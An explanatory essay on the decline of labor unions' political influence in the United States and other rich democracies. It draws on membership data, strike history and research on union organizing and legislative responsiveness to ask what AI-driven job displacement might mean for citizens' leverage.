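# What the political decline of labor unions suggests about citizens' influence if AI replaces human work

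## What unions did in politics and how far they have declined

A labor union is an organization of workers that negotiates with employers over pay and working conditions. In most rich democracies of the twentieth century, unions also backed parties, brought their members to the polls and pressed governments for laws on wages, pensions and health care. Their membership has since shrunk in nearly all of those countries. In the United States, about a third of workers belonged to a union in the middle of the twentieth century, and about a tenth do now.

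Some writers on artificial intelligence read this history as a warning. They argue that democratic governments listen to ordinary people partly because the economy needs their work, and that people replaced by machines could no longer press their demands by refusing to work. If they are right, displacement (machines replacing human workers, in single tasks or whole jobs) could weaken democracy even if everyone kept the vote. Whether the history of unions supports this worry depends on where unions got their influence.

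### Bargaining, strikes and coverage

In collective bargaining, a union negotiates one agreement for a whole group of employees, who would otherwise each negotiate alone. *Union Membership Trends in the United States* (Mayer, 2004), a research report for Congress, describes the rules that the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 sets for most American companies. An employer must bargain with the representative that a majority of its employees choose. If the employer does not recognize the union voluntarily, 30% of the employees can ask for a secret ballot run by the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency.

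A strike is a collective refusal to work. The employer loses output and the strikers lose pay, and the side that can bear the loss longer tends to get the better terms. Often the threat of a strike is enough. Federal employees cannot legally strike, and when Mayer wrote, most state and local governments also forbade their employees to strike. In private industry, strikes are legal but restricted. The legal scholar Ahmed White, in *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*, describes the settlement of the 1930s as a trade. Workers got higher pay, benefits and an end to persecution, and gave up most of their claim to control the work itself. They kept a right to strike on condition that they avoided too much disruption and honored existing contracts, and they came to use it mainly to win the next contract.

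Union density is the share of employees who are union members. Bargaining coverage is the share whose pay is set by a union agreement, whether or not they are members. To measure both, the American government asks employees whether they belong to a union or a similar association at their job, then asks those who say no whether a union contract covers them anyway. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) reports that 10.0% of employees were members in 2025 and another 1.2% were covered without being members. In France, by contrast, most employees are covered by a union agreement without being members.

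### The decline in numbers

The share of American workers who belong to unions, known as union density, rose quickly and then declined slowly. *A Brief Examination of Union Membership Data* (Romero and Whittaker, 2023) puts it at 12.8% in 1935 and 34.2% in 1945. It stayed above 30% until 1961, then fell to 22.2% by 1980 and 9.4% by 2022. The number of members kept rising long after density began to fall, because the workforce was growing faster than the unions were. Membership peaked at about 21 million in 1979 and was 14.7 million in 2025.

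The peak unionization rate depends on the denominator. Romero and Whittaker divide by everyone employed outside farming, including the self-employed, and get 33.5% for 1954. Mayer divides by employed workers and gets 28.3% for the same year. The official rate of 10.0% for 2025 is a share of wage and salary workers only. The rate has fallen whichever denominator is used.

Nearly all of the decline happened in private companies. More than one in three private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, according to *The case for tripling union membership*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stronger unions. In 2025, 5.9% did. Romero and Whittaker find that between 1984 and 2022 private-sector unions outside the railroads and airlines lost about 4.1 million members, while public-sector unions grew from 5.7 to 7.1 million members. In 2025, 32.9% of public employees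 belonged to a union. As a result, the two sectors now have almost the same number of union members, 7.3 million in government and 7.4 million in private firms, although government employs only about 15% of the workforce.

Manzo and Bruno (2026), in *The State of the Unions 2026*, report that American unions added 411,000 members in 2025, the largest gain since 2008. At that rate, membership would take about fifteen years to return to its 1979 level, and the workforce is now much larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls the membership rate "little changed" from 9.9% in 2024 and warns that the 2025 average is not strictly comparable with earlier ones because a government shutdown prevented the October survey. New organizing also remains rare by historical standards. Romero and Whittaker count an average of 5,544 representation elections a year from 1936 to 1981, compared with 1,363 in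 2022.

Unions have lost members, and the kind of worker who belongs to one has also changed. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) uses opinion surveys going back to 1936, with some 980,000 respondents. It finds that when membership peaked at mid-century, union households were much less educated than other households and more often nonwhite. Today the most unionized American occupations are in education, training and libraries. This matters for politics because a union that represents mostly teachers asks legislators for different things than a union of the same size that represents mostly steelworkers.

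Union density has also fallen in other rich countries, though from different starting levels. Average density across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has halved from 30% in 1985, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. The Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) shows that British unions reported 13.2 million members in 1979 and 6.7 million in 2023–24. Density has fallen even in Sweden, where unions help to administer unemployment benefits. The Swedish National Mediation Office's *Collective agreement coverage and the labour market organisations 2024* attributes most of that fall to blue-collar workers, of whom 77% were members in 2006 and 54% in 2024.

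France is unusual in combining low union membership with wide coverage by union agreements. Eurofound's *Working life country profile for France*, from the European Union's agency for research on working life, shows union density at about the American level. But the French labor ministry extends virtually every agreement to the entire sector, so employers must follow its pay terms even if they never signed it, and their employees benefit whether or not they belong to a union. Workers who do join tend to be activists, and almost one French union member in five is a serving employee representative.

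| | Union density | Bargaining coverage | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.0% (2025) | 11.2% (2025) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| United Kingdom | 22.4% (2025) | 39.9% of jobs (2025) | Department for Business and Trade |
| France | 10.3% (2019) | above 90% | Eurofound |
| Sweden | about 66% (2024) | 88% (2025) | Swedish National Mediation Office |
| OECD average | 15% (2023/24) | about 34% (2023/24) | OECD |

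The figures in the coverage column may be unreliable. The British figure comes from employers. When the government asks British employees, only 26.1% say that a union agreement affects their pay and conditions, and the department thinks that some of them do not know whether one does. The American figure also relies on employees' answers. The OECD warns that a high coverage rate can hide weak unions, or expired agreements whose terms are still formally valid.

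Density, by contrast, can make unions look weaker than they are. According to worker-participation.eu, a reference site on European labor relations, French unions have repeatedly brought workers out in mass actions despite their tiny membership. So neither number measures political influence. The American decline is a clearer case than most because it shows up in both.

### What unions did in politics

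Strikes were the unions' most visible political tool, because a stoppage on the railroads or in the coal mines quickly became a problem for the government as well as the employer. Most of their political work was more routine. They registered members and got them to vote. They used newspapers, meetings and shop-floor conversation to tell members what the legislature was considering and how politicians had voted. They paid for campaigns, and in 1943 the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of American industrial unions, set up the first political action committee in the United States. They supplied candidates, most of all in Britain, where unions helped found the Labour Party in 1900 and sponsored many of its members of parliament for decades. They also lobbied, often for people outside the unions. American unions campaigned hard for Medicare, the public health insurance for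 older people that Congress passed in 1965, which covers retirees who never belonged to a union.

These activities gave workers political voice, meaning the ability of a group to get government to act on its wishes, beyond the formal right to vote. That voice came from two sources, economic leverage and organizational power. Strikes depend on economic leverage, the ability to impose costs on employers or the state by withdrawing work. (Bargaining power is this leverage when a union uses it to negotiate pay and conditions with an employer.) Canvassing, campaign money and lobbying depend on organizational power, the influence a group gets from members, money, staff, information and coordination, whether or not it can stop production.

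Being organized and being able to disrupt work by striking don't always go together. If a port automates its cranes, the dockworkers' union may keep its members, funds and phone lists for years, even though its strikes no longer stop any ships. By contrast, the programmers who run a bank's payment system could halt it by all staying home on the same day, but they have no way of agreeing to do so.

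In practice, unions' organization and bargaining power were hard to separate. Strikes took organization, and the raises that unions won with their bargaining power gave workers a reason to join and pay dues. Still, American membership figures suggest that organization does not simply follow bargaining power. The share of workers in unions has held up best in government, where most employees had no legal right to strike, and has collapsed in private companies, where most employees have that right. This evidence is weak, partly because a legal ban does not remove bargaining power altogether. Teachers in West Virginia struck in 2018 in defiance of state law and won a raise. Public employers may also resist unions less in the first place.

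In Verfassungsblog's *Democracy and Work* (2025), the labor-law scholars Alan Bogg and Cynthia Estlund observe that unions declined alongside political parties and civic and fraternal associations, which also used to stand between citizens and the state. Fraternal lodges never had any production to stop, so if they lost members in the same decades, part of the unions' decline may have been a general weakening of such organizations that would have happened regardless of what happened to strikes. Bogg and Estlund add that union decline also had its own causes, including the shift from factories to offices and services, so the general weakening can explain only part of it.

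### Two older distinctions

Economists have long divided what unions do differently. *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), by Richard Freeman and James Medoff, distinguishes a monopoly face of unionism from a voice face. The monopoly face is a union's use of its control over the supply of labor to push wages above the competitive level. The voice face is its role as a channel through which workers can tell management what is wrong and get it fixed. Most studies that Mayer surveyed put the wages of union workers 10% to 30% above those of similar nonunion workers, which is evidence of the monopoly face. Unionized workers also quit less. Higher pay would itself reduce quitting, but Freeman and Medoff found fewer resignations among union members even when they compared workers on similar pay, and they attributed the difference to voice.

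They took the word "voice" from Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when a firm, party or state they depend on gets worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice).

Freeman and Medoff's two faces of unionism, monopoly and voice, correspond only roughly to economic leverage and organizational power. Voice mainly concerns relations between workers and managers, and it depends partly on leverage, because managers have more reason to listen to a grievance when the workers behind it can stop production. The monopoly face does not rest on strikes alone, since a union can also raise wages by limiting how many people enter the training programs it runs. Lobbying belongs to both faces, because a union can ask a legislature for privileges of its own or for benefits that go to everyone. Freeman and Medoff concluded from the American record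 that unions had been much more successful with general social legislation than with laws to strengthen their own monopoly power.

Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice fits strikes even less well. A strike is a kind of exit because the workers walk out, but they intend to return, and they leave in order to be heard. Hirschman placed the consumer boycott on the border between the two, and the strike belongs there too.

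He also made two claims about how exit and voice interact, and they have opposite implications for displaced workers. The first is that voice works better when backed by a credible threat of exit. A worker whom the employer would be glad to lose cannot make that threat, and the worry about AI is the same problem on a larger scale. The second is that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who would complain most effectively are often the first to leave. People with nowhere else to go have the strongest reason to speak up and organize. Both claims would apply to displaced citizens, because they could not threaten to withdraw work that nobody needed and most of them could not leave their country.

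### What would count as an answer

The lessons of union history for AI depend on how much of unions' political influence came from leverage and how much from organization. If it was mostly leverage, governments should have paid less attention to workers once strikes lost their force, even where unions kept their members and money. If it was mostly organization, influence should have followed membership, including among employees who could not lawfully strike, and groups that never had any work to withhold should sometimes get their way as well. Leverage and membership fell together in most of American private industry, which fits both explanations, so the more useful evidence comes from cases where the two did not change together.

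Even a clear result in favor of organization would leave open who would pay for it. Union dues came out of wages, so a population without wages would need another source of money. The loss of leverage would also be wider if AI replaced human work. The workers who lost their leverage in the late twentieth century lived in economies that still depended on the labor of most other people, many of whom voted for the same parties and wanted the same laws.

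## How the power to stop work became political influence

In May 1902 about 140,000 miners in the hard-coal fields of Pennsylvania stopped work. Coal ran short in eastern cities, the price climbed, and by October people there faced a winter without heat. President Theodore Roosevelt had no clear legal authority to intervene, but he called both sides to Washington, and when the mine owners refused to give way, he prepared to have the army run the mines. The owners then agreed to let a commission settle the dispute. It gave the miners a 10% raise and a shorter day but did not make the companies recognize their union.

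Workers ordinarily turn economic leverage into political influence by striking. When they stop work together, output falls by an amount that depends on stockpiles and on whether anyone else can do the work. The employer loses sales, and if the product is coal or transport, people outside the dispute go cold or can't travel. The government then acts to end the disruption.

A government facing a strike does not have to side with the workers. In 1894, railroad workers supporting strikers at the Pullman company halted trains across much of the country. President Grover Cleveland's administration obtained a court injunction and sent in troops, and a court jailed the union's leader. A costly stoppage gives a government reason to settle or to use force, and its choice depends on who holds office and how much force voters will tolerate.

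Strikes bring political influence more directly when the employer is the government. A school district has no profit to lose, so strikes by public employees generally work by putting political pressure on officials (Hertel-Fernandez, Naidu and Reich 2019).

Owners of capital can put similar pressure on a government with much less effort. The state needs tax revenue, which depends on investment. An investor can withhold money without consulting anyone, while a worker who stops work alone just loses a job. In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019), the sociologist Adaner Usmani concludes from this that the rich will always have more power over the state than the poor, but that the gap narrows when economic change puts more of the poor in jobs where they can disrupt production.

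### Position and organization

Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguishes two sources of workers' power. Structural power comes simply from workers' place in the economy. Associational power comes from forming collective organizations, chiefly unions and parties but also works councils and sometimes community groups.

Silver (2003) divides workers' structural power into two kinds in *Forces of Labor*, a history of labor unrest since 1870. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live for a time on something other than wages. They have workplace bargaining power when they hold key positions in a process so tightly connected that a stoppage at one point spreads far beyond it.

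Associational power is almost the same as organizational power. Structural power is only part of economic leverage, because workers also need enough organization to use their position.

Workers sometimes need only a little organization to stop production. In Silver's account, the assembly line reduced car workers' marketplace power, since firms could now hire people with no craft skill, and it brought in a mass of workers whom the existing unions could not easily absorb. But it also let a few activists at one point on the line stop an entire plant, and a strike at a plant that made a key part could stop an entire company. In textile mills, by contrast, workers ran large numbers of similar machines in parallel, so a stoppage by some of them left the other machines running, according to a summary of Silver's argument on the socialist site rs21.

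In the winter of 1936–37, an occupation by General Motors workers set off a wave of strikes. Unemployment was high and the union was weak, yet the company recognized it in February. The workers' position on the assembly line, where they could stop production, had made up for much of the organization they lacked. They were also lucky that Michigan's new governor, Frank Murphy, had won office with labor's support a few months earlier. He sent the National Guard to Flint but did not use it to clear the factories.

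### An illustration: the last task at the port

Suppose a port moves containers in ten essential steps, each done by a crew of the same size. The port automates the steps one at a time, and each crew leaves when a machine takes over its work. After nine steps have been automated, only a tenth of the original workforce remains, but a walkout by that last crew would still stop every container. A strike can therefore halt the port's whole output until the last step is automated, after which it has no effect.

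Suppose a company picks fruit in ten separate orchards of equal size, and machines have replaced the pickers in nine of them. If the pickers in the tenth strike, the machines keep working and the company loses only a tenth of its harvest. The pickers' leverage has shrunk in proportion to their share of the work.

Most production falls between the port and the orchards. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose all tasks matter equally, machines do a share *m* of them, and people stop doing the rest. In the standard formula, if σ is above 1, output falls to a fraction of its normal level equal to *m* raised to the power σ/(σ − 1), which is *m* squared when σ is 2. If σ is 1 or less, losing any task completely brings output to zero, as at the port.

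| Tasks done by machines | Output lost in a strike: port (σ of 1 or less) | In between (σ = 2) | Orchards (tasks simply add up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 9 of 10 | 100% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So workers' leverage can stay high while their share of the work falls, and then disappear very quickly. Anyone at the port who judged the future by past strikes would not see the loss coming.

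But the lost output is only an upper limit on what a strike can win. A crew of thirty is much easier to replace than a workforce of three hundred, and supervisors may be able to fill in for a month. A small crew is also cheaper to satisfy. The port could double the last crew's pay for about as much extra as it used to pay any one of the other nine crews, and thirty well-paid workers have no particular reason to strike for other people's pensions. Each strike also gives the port more reason to automate the last step.

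In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the software writer Fernando Borretti, who expects AI to end this kind of leverage for everyone, applies the same reasoning to whole countries. Borretti's example is France, where services are about 80% of the economy but strikes in the remaining 20% can still paralyze it. On this view, office workers benefit from the leverage of truck drivers and dockworkers, which would explain why rich democracies did not turn authoritarian as they moved into services. Borretti is uneasy with the argument because it is hard to falsify, since democracy could look healthy until machines did the last of the material work. That objection seems only partly right to me, because the argument could be tested if someone named the essential tasks in advance.

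### Coal and oil

In the best-known historical argument of this kind, *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that coal gave workers unusual power over industrial states. Miners worked underground in small groups, away from their managers, and the coal then had to travel along a few railways and canals and through a few ports. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut off most of a country's energy by acting together. Mitchell linked that ability to the spread of the vote, labor parties and social insurance in the decades around 1900.

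Oil took fewer workers than coal to produce the same energy. They worked above ground, where supervisors could watch them, and pumps and pipelines moved much of the oil. If strikers closed one port, a tanker could sail to another. Mitchell argued that American planners after 1945 encouraged western Europe to switch from coal to oil partly to weaken the coal miners.

A common criticism of Mitchell is that he attributes too much to the fuel. Prussia had the Ruhr coalfield and still weighted votes by tax payments until 1918. Britain's miners lost their 1926 dispute even though other unions briefly joined them in a general strike. Oil workers were not always weak, either. Silver, drawing on the historian Charles Bergquist, notes that small groups of workers in a poor country's main export industry, or on its docks and railways, have been able to disrupt the whole economy. In late 1978, striking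 oil workers cut off most of Iran's exports and helped bring down the Shah, although democracy did not follow.

The point about routes and substitutes still holds despite the criticism. Coal miners had leverage while the country had no other fuel and few other ways to move coal. When oil arrived, they lost much of that leverage even though they were as well organized as before.

Workers' leverage has risen as well as fallen. Silver points out that just-in-time production, in which parts arrive only as the factory needs them, makes companies more vulnerable to stoppages, including those by the workers who transport the parts. The assembly line strengthened the labor movement, which observers in the early twentieth century had expected it to destroy.

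### Disruption and the spread of democracy

Examples of single strikes can always be countered with other examples. In a 2018 study, Usmani tried to test the idea across dozens of countries over much of the modern period. He measured ordinary people's disruptive power by the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. Other things being equal, the quality of a country's democracy rose as that share grew. A strong landlord class had the opposite effect. Landlords often relied on coerced labor, and they could not move their land abroad.

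The measure does not separate workers' leverage from their organization. Factories and mines gave workers something to shut down, but they also brought many workers together, which made it easier for unions to recruit them. Usmani counts both as sources of disruptive capacity. The results therefore support the claim that industrial employment helped democracy, but they do not show how much of that effect came from the ability to stop production. Usmani also found some evidence that education and democratic neighbors made democracy more likely.

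In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social group dominated each major mass movement against a government worldwide from 1900 to 2006. They compared what happened afterward with what happened after other movements and where there was no mass movement. Movements dominated by industrial workers were the most likely to bring democracy, even after allowing for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. The link was stronger in urban societies and in more recent decades.

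Besides striking, industrial workers could coordinate a challenge to a dictatorship through unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties, according to Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig's *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019). *The Pillars of Protest*, by Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen, describes research on the Arab Spring that gives a similar explanation for why mass protest worked better in Tunisia than in Egypt. Tunisian unions could keep protests going day after day in many places and industries, while Egyptian activists relied on the crowds that gathered for Friday prayers.

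Workers' movements were also more peaceful, and peaceful movements succeed more often. According to Dahl and colleagues, 69% of movements dominated by industrial workers used nonviolent tactics, against 25% of those led by peasants. Student movements also do better than average, although students have little economic leverage. Research that Dahl and colleagues cite attributes this to students' greater use of nonviolence, which may also explain some of the workers' success.

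Fear of revolution is another rival explanation. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, argue that the Bolshevik Revolution of 1917 made elites in other countries take the threat of revolt more seriously and respond by giving urban workers shorter hours and larger social benefits. Usmani doubts that the threat of sudden rebellion was the main source of the poor's power. It is difficult to separate the effect of this fear from that of the power to stop work, because the workers who could stop the factories were usually the same people whom governments expected to revolt.

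Silver argues that war also gave workers bargaining power over their own states in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, because governments needed them in the arms factories and at the front. Governments tried to secure their loyalty by extending their rights as workers and as citizens. Workers had real leverage, but part of it came from the need for soldiers rather than for their labor.

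Most of this evidence also concerns countries that were becoming democratic while they industrialized, and helping to win the vote in 1910 is different from influencing an established democracy in 2026. Evelyne Huber and John Stephens helped write a classic 1992 study that gave the organized working class a central role in democratization. Looking back on it in the political science newsletter Democracy and Autocracy, they called it "very much a book about democracy in the industrial age".

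### Who won the 1935 labor law?

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is a better test of influence inside a democracy. Strikes had spread through Toledo, Minneapolis and San Francisco in 1934, and a huge textile strike followed that September. The political scientist Michael Goldfield argued in 1989 that this unrest, and the radicals who led much of it, forced the government to pass the Act. Officials wanted a law that would channel the conflict before it got worse.

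Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold disagreed, giving more weight to the Democrats' gains in the 1934 elections and to Senator Robert Wagner and the officials around him. Those officials had worked with earlier labor boards and had learned that employers could ignore a board that had no power to enforce its decisions.

The order of events partly supports both sides, so I don't think it can settle the dispute alone. In June 1934, in the middle of the strikes, Congress set aside Wagner's first bill and passed a weak substitute. It passed the strong law a year later, after the election, which fits Skocpol and Finegold's argument. But the strikes came before both the election and the law, so the unrest may have influenced the law partly through the voters.

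White credits officials such as Wagner and Labor Secretary Frances Perkins with much of the work but also considers labor activism essential. The role of activism is clearest after the law passed, when many large companies refused to comply. The sit-down strikes of 1936 and 1937, in which workers occupied their factories, helped break that resistance.

The decades before 1935 suggest that disruption alone was not enough to win political influence. Strikers had few allies in government, and forty years of disruption brought them mostly repression. White counts roughly 60,000 American strikes between 1880 and 1920, involving over 20 million workers, and more than 1,000 people died in them. Between 1917 and 1921, almost half the states made it a felony to advocate industrial change through sabotage or other crimes, or to belong to a group that did. By the mid-1920s the labor movement was nearly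 irrelevant. According to White, the harm from this conflict persuaded some reformers that the country needed a compromise, but they did not get one until the Depression.

### When strikes stopped working

American employers have a strong defense against strikes. They may not fire workers for striking over pay or conditions, but a 1938 Supreme Court decision lets them hire permanent replacements. Replaced strikers get only the first chance at any job that opens later, according to NerdWallet, a personal-finance site. Equitable Growth's *Schooled by strikes* traces employers' readiness to use replacements to the 1980s, and especially to the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981.

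Nearly 13,000 of the 17,500 members of the air traffic controllers' union, PATCO, walked out on August 3, 1981. They wanted higher pay, a shorter week and better retirement terms. As federal employees they had no right to strike, and President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. He then fired 11,345 of them and barred them from federal employment for life, according to The Intercept (2021). By October the union had lost its legal right to represent controllers. President Bill Clinton lifted the ban in 1993, but the Federal Aviation Administration rehired fewer than 10% of the strikers.

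In theory, few groups have had a stronger position, because airliners cannot safely fly without controllers, just as containers at the imaginary port cannot skip a step. But the strikers themselves turned out not to be essential, because the government kept a reduced schedule going with supervisors, military controllers and the union members who had stayed at work. Political connections did not save the strikers either. PATCO had endorsed Reagan in the 1980 election, and Reagan had held a flattering private meeting with its president during the campaign, as Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike* recounts.

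Controllers had more success in January 2019. They had been working without pay during a long government shutdown, and one Friday enough of them stayed home to delay flights into New York and other cities. President Donald Trump agreed to reopen the government that same day. An article on the history site Bunk described this as a sign that labor still had some power, "at least when public opinion is on its side". Pressure to end the shutdown had been building for weeks, so the absences were not the only cause. Still, the controllers were asking only for the pay they were owed, and the government had no replacements ready.

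Large strikes had become rare long before then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) counts 470 strikes and lockouts of at least 1,000 workers in 1952, 5 in 2009 and 30 in 2025. White gives 381 for 1970. For 2023, which many commentators called the "Year of the Strike", White counts 470 strikes of all sizes, as many as the large stoppages alone in 1952.

Large work stoppages rose from 7 in 2017 to at least 30 in each year from 2023 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *30 major work stoppages began in 2025 and idled 306,800 workers* (2026). But Becker's Hospital Review's *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* (2026) reports that a separate count, which includes small stoppages, fell by nearly 16% in 2025, even though stoppages in health care and social assistance rose by 58%.

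The strikers have changed too. Of the 306,800 workers in large stoppages that began in 2025, 232,800 worked for state or local governments and only 6,200 worked in manufacturing. Public employees lost about three days of work each, on average, and private employees nearly eleven. A three-day strike by public employees does little lasting damage to production and looks more like a way to get the attention of officials and voters.

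Private employers have less to fear from a strike than they once did. *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions* (Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2024) used a long-running survey of the same American households and found that before the 1980s, workers' wages rose by 5% to 10% after a strike. Since then, strikes have brought no wage gain on average, and other surveys and union contracts show no gain in hours or benefits. Participation in strikes fell by 90% between 1970 and 2000.

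Strikes that show zero effect in these figures may still have achieved something. If a strike stops an employer from cutting pay by a tenth, wages stay where they were and the strike appears to have had no effect. Many strikes of the 1980s were defensive in this way. But workers who have to strike just to keep their existing pay have lost bargaining power.

It is harder to say how much of this the PATCO dispute caused. *The Impact of Post-PATCO Labor Relations on U.S. Union Wages* found that union wages grew more slowly from the 1981 replacements onward, even after controlling for other influences. But a deep recession began that year, and foreign competition was growing. Massenkoff and Wilmers blame both broad changes in the labor market and a narrower worsening of labor relations. Reagan may have shown private employers that they could get away with replacing strikers, at a time when they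 already had stronger reasons to try it.

Teachers have done better. In University at Albany's *5 Questions with Melissa Arnold Lyon on the Impacts of Teacher Strikes*, Lyon reports that strikes raised teachers' compensation by 6%, funded by new revenue, and made political candidates far more likely to prioritize education. The typical strike was short and kept public support. So strikes still work in at least one setting where the employer has no profits to lose. They work partly because parents need the schools open, which gives teachers leverage, and partly because strikes are good publicity, which a group might get in other ways.

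### Why strong unions may strike less

Unions may strike less because they have found a better way to get what they want, in which case fewer strikes would not show weakness. The sociologists Walter Korpi and Michael Shalev argued around 1980 that this happened in Sweden. Swedish workers were among the most frequent strikers in the industrial world until the 1930s. The Social Democrats, the party allied with the unions, then took lasting control of the government, and strikes became rare for decades. Workers could now get full employment and social benefits through parliament, without losing pay by striking. In the United States and Canada, where no labor party governed nationally, strikes remained common after the Second World War.

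Unions can strike less because they are getting what they want from government, so the number of strikes can't be used to measure workers' influence. But this doesn't explain the decline in strikes by American unions. Their private-sector membership also fell, and the strikes that still took place stopped raising pay. We wouldn't expect this if unions had given up striking because they were getting their way in Washington.

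Swedish unions may have kept their leverage after the strikes stopped. In 1938, after years of costly conflict, the main union federation and the employers signed an agreement on how to settle their disputes. The employers knew that strikes would cost them money and that, if the talks failed, the governing Social Democrats, who were allied with the unions, were ready to legislate.

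## How unions organized workers politically and what paid for it

Swedish unions could turn to parliament because they had spent decades building a party and getting their members to vote. American unions never had their own national party, but they did much of the same work for the Democrats. That work takes people to knock on doors and money to pay the staff who organize them, and unions got both from the workplace.

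### From the shop floor to Congress

Political organizing in a union starts with coworkers who see each other every day. In a study of the 1948 presidential election in Elmira, New York, Bernard Berelson and colleagues found that talk among workers in unionized plants increased support for the Democrats, although local union leaders did little campaigning.

Union dues pay for political work that can't be done through conversation, such as lobbying. In 2011, four large unions in Michigan reported spending about $29 million between them on campaigns and lobbying, according to *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018). Federal law does not let unions give dues money to candidates for Congress, so those contributions come from separate funds that members pay into voluntarily. Dues can still pay the staff who ask members to contribute to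 these funds.

Unions also change what their members think about particular laws. The United Auto Workers opposed a trade agreement with South Korea until late 2010, then endorsed a renegotiated version. In *Informed Preferences?* (2017), the political scientists Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit used that reversal, and the fact that some workers can opt out of their union while others can't, to separate unions' influence on their members from differences in who joins. They concluded that differences in who joins explained at most a quarter of the gap between members' and nonmembers' views on trade.

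People are more likely to vote if someone asks them in person. An analysis of 71 canvassing experiments, which Feigenbaum and colleagues cite, found that contact raised turnout by about 2.5 percentage points on average. A union has an advantage because its canvasser may be someone the voter already knows from work.

Unions also help find candidates. At least half of Americans are working class, but only about 3% of state legislators in 2007 came from working-class jobs, partly because party leaders seldom encourage such people to run. Legislatures have more police officers in states with stronger police unions, and more construction workers in states with stronger construction unions. This is only a correlation, since a state with many construction workers might have more of them in both its unions and its legislature anyway.

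After the election, unions help lawmakers learn what their constituents want. A congressional office rarely has a poll of its own district on a particular bill, so the staff guess from letters, meetings and local groups. Their guesses tend to lean toward conservative and business interests. *Labor Unions and Unequal Representation* (Stegmueller, Becher and Käppner, 2018) describes research that found the guesses were more accurate in districts with more union members.

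### The same number of members, organized differently

Most research on unions in politics measures membership, but in private industry membership and the ability to strike declined together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Becher, Stegmueller and Käppner (2018) came closer to testing organization alone in *Local Union Organization and Lawmaking in the U.S. Congress*. They asked whether the way a district's union members are divided among local unions matters when the number of members is the same.

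A local union, or "local", is the basic unit of an American union, often covering a single workplace. The typical local has slightly more than 100 members, but some have many thousands. Locals must file a yearly report with the Department of Labor that gives their address and membership. Becher and colleagues mapped nearly 30,000 locals to House of Representatives districts, then calculated the share of each district's union members who belonged to its four largest locals, which they called concentration.

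The concentration of union members in a few large locals was almost unrelated to the number of members in a district. For example, California's 4th and 12th districts each had about 40,000 union members, but the four largest locals had 92% of them in the 4th and only about half in the 12th.

The researchers then compared how representatives voted between 2005 and 2012, using a standard score that places each legislator on a scale from left to right. Among districts with the same number of union members, representatives voted further left where those members were spread across more locals. Where members were less concentrated in a few locals by one standard deviation, a measure of how much districts typically differ from one another, representatives voted 0.14 standard deviations further left. Where membership was one standard deviation higher, they voted 0.16 further left, so the way members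 were organized mattered nearly as much as how many there were.

The effect also appeared in individual votes. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, won final passage by a handful of votes. One standard deviation more union members made a representative 11.7 percentage points more likely to vote for it, and one standard deviation less concentration added 6.5 points.

Becher and colleagues predicted that smaller locals would do more because of social pressure. Members are much more likely to notice who didn't turn up to canvass in a local of a hundred people than in one of ten thousand. There were also good reasons to expect the opposite result. If a district has fifty locals, each leader can leave the campaigning to the others, and one big union ought to coordinate better.

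The result held after controlling for the number of firms in a district and its mix of industries, which suggests that it didn't simply reflect local economies where one big employer meant one big union. It also held after controlling for how the district voted in the 2000 presidential election and how much business gave to its representative. Part of the variation in concentration seems to go back to the 1930s, when Americans disagreed about whether unions should organize by craft or more broadly.

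Economic leverage is unlikely to explain this result, because dividing the same members among more locals gives them no obvious extra ability to stop production. If anything, one local covering an entire car plant can do more damage by striking than twenty locals in twenty small shops. The study therefore supports the view that organization has political effects apart from economic leverage.

That support is limited, though. The researchers did not measure anyone's ability to strike and did not observe social pressure directly. Concentration changes so slowly that they had to compare districts, which may differ in ways they didn't measure. Their records also leave out unions made up entirely of state or local government employees, which don't have to file. And voting further to the left does not necessarily mean doing what workers want.

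### Whose views representatives follow

*Curbing Unequal Representation* (Becher and Stegmueller, 2019) tests whether unions make lawmakers follow the wishes of poorer people. It uses surveys in which 223,000 people said how they would vote on bills before Congress, including a minimum wage increase and a trade agreement with Central America. The researchers adjusted the answers to match each district's population and compared the views of the poorest and richest thirds with how the district's representative voted on 27 bills.

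Responsiveness here means how closely lawmakers' decisions follow the preferences of a given group of constituents. A representative was 13.6 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill when support for it among the richest third of constituents was one standard deviation higher. The same difference among the poorest third was associated with an increase of only 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

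Unions narrowed this gap. In districts with one standard deviation more union members, representatives were about 6 to 8 points more responsive to the poor in the researchers' preferred estimates, and roughly 5 points less responsive to the rich. The figure for the poor ranged from 4.5 to 10.8 points, depending on which other differences between districts the researchers accounted for. The published version, *Reducing Unequal Representation* (2020), concludes that where unions are relatively strong, representatives respond about equally to rich and poor.

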